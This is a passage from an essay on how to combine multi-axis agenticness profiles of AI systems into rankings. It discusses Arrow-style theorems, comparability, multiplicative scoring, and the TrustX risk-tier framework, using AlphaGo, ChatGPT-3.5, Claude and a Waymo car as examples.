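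Okasha describes an exception for quantities that have a true zero and are never negative, such as length. Percentage changes in such quantities are comparable even when their units are not, so a scorer can combine the quantities by multiplying them. For example, changing a time horizon from hours to minutes multiplies every system's product by 60 and leaves the order the same. If the scorer added the quantities instead, the same change would make the time horizon outweigh everything else. The exception doesn't cover the published levels, because A.4 does not mean twice as much autonomy as A.2.

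A detailed scorecard also mixes kinds of scale. The one for AlphaZero and Claude Fable 5.2 includes hours, numbered levels and verbal grades. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya that applies when axes fall into groups that are not comparable with one another. According to the theorem, if a ranking rule meets conditions like Arrow's, and small enough changes in the scores never overturn a clear result, the rule must ignore every group but one.

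Hedden and Nebel think both theorems rest on a mistake about what numbers represent. Suppose two people measure the same objects, and all of one person's numbers are twice the other's. They may disagree about how big the objects are, or one may be using inches and the other half inches. The theorems require a rule to treat these cases alike, even though a real difference in size might matter and a change of units doesn't change the objects. Hedden and Nebel therefore propose applying rules to the measured properties, such as size, instead of to the numbers.

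For agentic profiles, this means working from the definitions of the levels. A scorer can judge that AlphaGo's independence in choosing moves does not make up for its confinement to a single game, and relabeling A.3 as 7 would not affect that judgment because it does not change what an A.3 system can do. The relabeling argument is a good objection to adding up level numbers, but not to every overall ranking.

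Hedden and Nebel's solution allows a very wide range of rules without determining which one is right. Okasha similarly argues, by a different route, that Arrow's theorem leaves no acceptable rule but richer information leaves many. The abundance of acceptable rules was the original complaint of the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists could rationally weigh the same criteria differently. Boyer Kassem (2026) notes in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* that scientists may also interpret a criterion differently. People who score agents face both problems, since they can disagree about what autonomy means and how much it should count.

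### Whether "more agentic" always has an answer

Dung treats a system's agency as a point in a five-dimensional space and does not assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, since each may be more agentic in different respects. On this view, the full answer to whether AlphaGo is more agentic than ChatGPT-3.5 may be that AlphaGo is ahead on autonomy and behind on the other axes.

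Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue in *The Case for Comparability* that if two things can each be compared with itself in some respect, such as being tall or good, then one of them is at least as tall or as good as the other. They acknowledge that many philosophers reject this, but argue that without it, several patterns of reasoning that seem obviously valid would be hard to explain. If they are right and "agentic" is an ordinary comparative word, then either AlphaGo is at least as agentic as ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-3.5 is at least as agentic as AlphaGo.

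A well-known argument against this view uses small improvements. Suppose neither the Waymo car nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems more agentic than the other. If they were equally agentic, any improvement to the car would put it ahead. But suppose engineers make the car slightly better at navigating roadworks, and the comparison still seems just as unclear. Then apparently neither was more agentic than the other, and they were not equal either.

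A defender of comparability can reply that "agentic" is vague, so there may be an answer even if nobody can tell what it is, just as one of two crowds may be larger even when both are too big to count. I can't settle this dispute from the profiles, but it maklittle practical difference here, because comparability guarantees that an answer exists but gives no method for finding it.

Chan and colleagues hold that a system has more agency overall the more of their four characteristics it has, "particularly in combination". The first part is consistent with dominance. The second part suggests that the characteristics reinforce one another, which a simple sum cannot represent. Suppose one system scores 4 and 0 on two characteristics and another scores 2 and 2. Both sums are 4, but the products are 0 and 4, so multiplying ranks the second system higher because it combines the two characteristics.

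Multiplying also fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rule that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent. A system that could only observe, but had the top level on the other three axes, would have a sum of 15, higher than the Waymo car's, and a product of 0. For the published profiles, the products are 128 for the car, 108 for Claude, 36 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 6 for AlphaGo, which is the same order as the sums. But relabeling the levels can still change the order. If generality levels 3, 4 and 5 became 4, 5 and 6, Claude's product would rise to 144 and pass the car's.

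Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale averages scores for engaged and idle behavior separately and never merges the two averages. Merging them would require deciding how much idle behavior matters. Claude Code scores higher than ChatGPT while engaged and lower while idle, so ChatGPT would rank higher if engaged behavior got less than two-sevenths of the weight. Presgraves concedes that even the separate averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, and that nobody has established either. Presgraves therefore treats the full profile as the main result.

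### Ranking systems for one purpose

A regulator with a limited number of inspectors, for example, has to decide which systems to inspect first, and a profile alone isn't enough to decide that. Like others with a decision to make, the regulator may not care which system is more agentic in general. A ranking for a stated purpose is easier to defend, because the purpose gives a reason to weight some axes more than others.

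Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already combine scores within one axis, efficacy. To indicate potential impact and risk, their efficacy level treats one step of control as equivalent to one step in the kind of environment. They say that these weights may need adjusting for particular uses. Anyone who accepts an efficacy score has therefore already accepted a small combined ranking.

They also connect each axis with different concerns of governance. Taking the most relevant axis for three of these concerns gives three different rankings.

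| Purpose | Axis | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing direct harm | Efficacy | Waymo car, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo |
| Deciding how closely to monitor a system | Autonomy | Waymo car, then Claude and AlphaGo level, then ChatGPT-3.5 |
| Anticipating effects on many kinds of work | Generality | Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 level, then Waymo car, then AlphaGo |

All three can be right, since they answer different questions. But choosing a single axis doesn't settle the ranking, because someone ranking systems by risk still has to compare a car that could kill a pedestrian with an assistant that could leak thousands of people's records.

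Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer a complete method for ranking by risk. An organization scores its agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. The framework averages the scores and also records the highest. It has three tiers:

- *High risk* if any dimension scores 3, or if the user can only observe the agent (L5 on the scale of user roles).
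- *Medium risk* if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. An L3 or L4 autonomy level can also raise a borderline agent to this tier.
- *Low risk* if every dimension scores 1.

Some of their illustrative examples show how the rules work.

| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Average | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | L5 | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | L3 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
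| Decision-support system | L1–L2 | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | L3 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |

The decision-support system has a low average but is in the top tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records. Liu and colleagues designed the framework this way because they believe no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one.

The paper says that the average helps to separate medium from low risk, but under its rules the tier depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level. An average of 1.5 requires at least one dimension to score 2 or more, and a single 2 is already enough for the medium tier.

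Using the highest score avoids the problem of unequal steps, but it requires a 3 to mean the same thing on every dimension. The framework does this, in principle, by defining every 3 as high risk. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a similar way around Arrow's theorem when comparing scientific theories. The agentic profiles have no such common language, because nothing makes a 4 for goal complexity equivalent to a 4 for efficacy.

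Under this method, one score can move an agent into the top tier, so a single scoring mistake can put an agent in the wrong tier. The transaction agents in the example execute purchases and payments, yet they score only 1 for the authority to act. The framework's definitions give a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would put such agents in the high tier. The tiers also separate systems poorly. Of the seven types of agent in the examples, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the method too restrictive, but argue that identifying serious risks early leads to better products in the long run.

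AlphaZero's operators can only watch a match or stop it, which puts it at L5, so the rules would place it in the same tier as a surgical robot. This isn't a fair test of the framework, which is meant for agents that organizations build for their own use, but it shows how much a risk ranking depends on the rule used to combine the scores. By contrast, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system confined to a simulated environment may need only basic controls.

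Ranking systems by risk can produce a different order from ranking them by agenticness. In the TrustX examples, the decision-support system is riskier than the transaction agent, although it has less autonomy. The framework partly separates risk from agenticness by classifying how agentic a system is with a separate checklist that does not affect the risk tier.

Rankings for a purpose have the advantage that people can test them. If systems in the medium tier caused more serious incidents than those in the high tier, the organization would have a reason to change the rules. It is much harder to say what evidence would show that the weights for agenticness in general were wrong.
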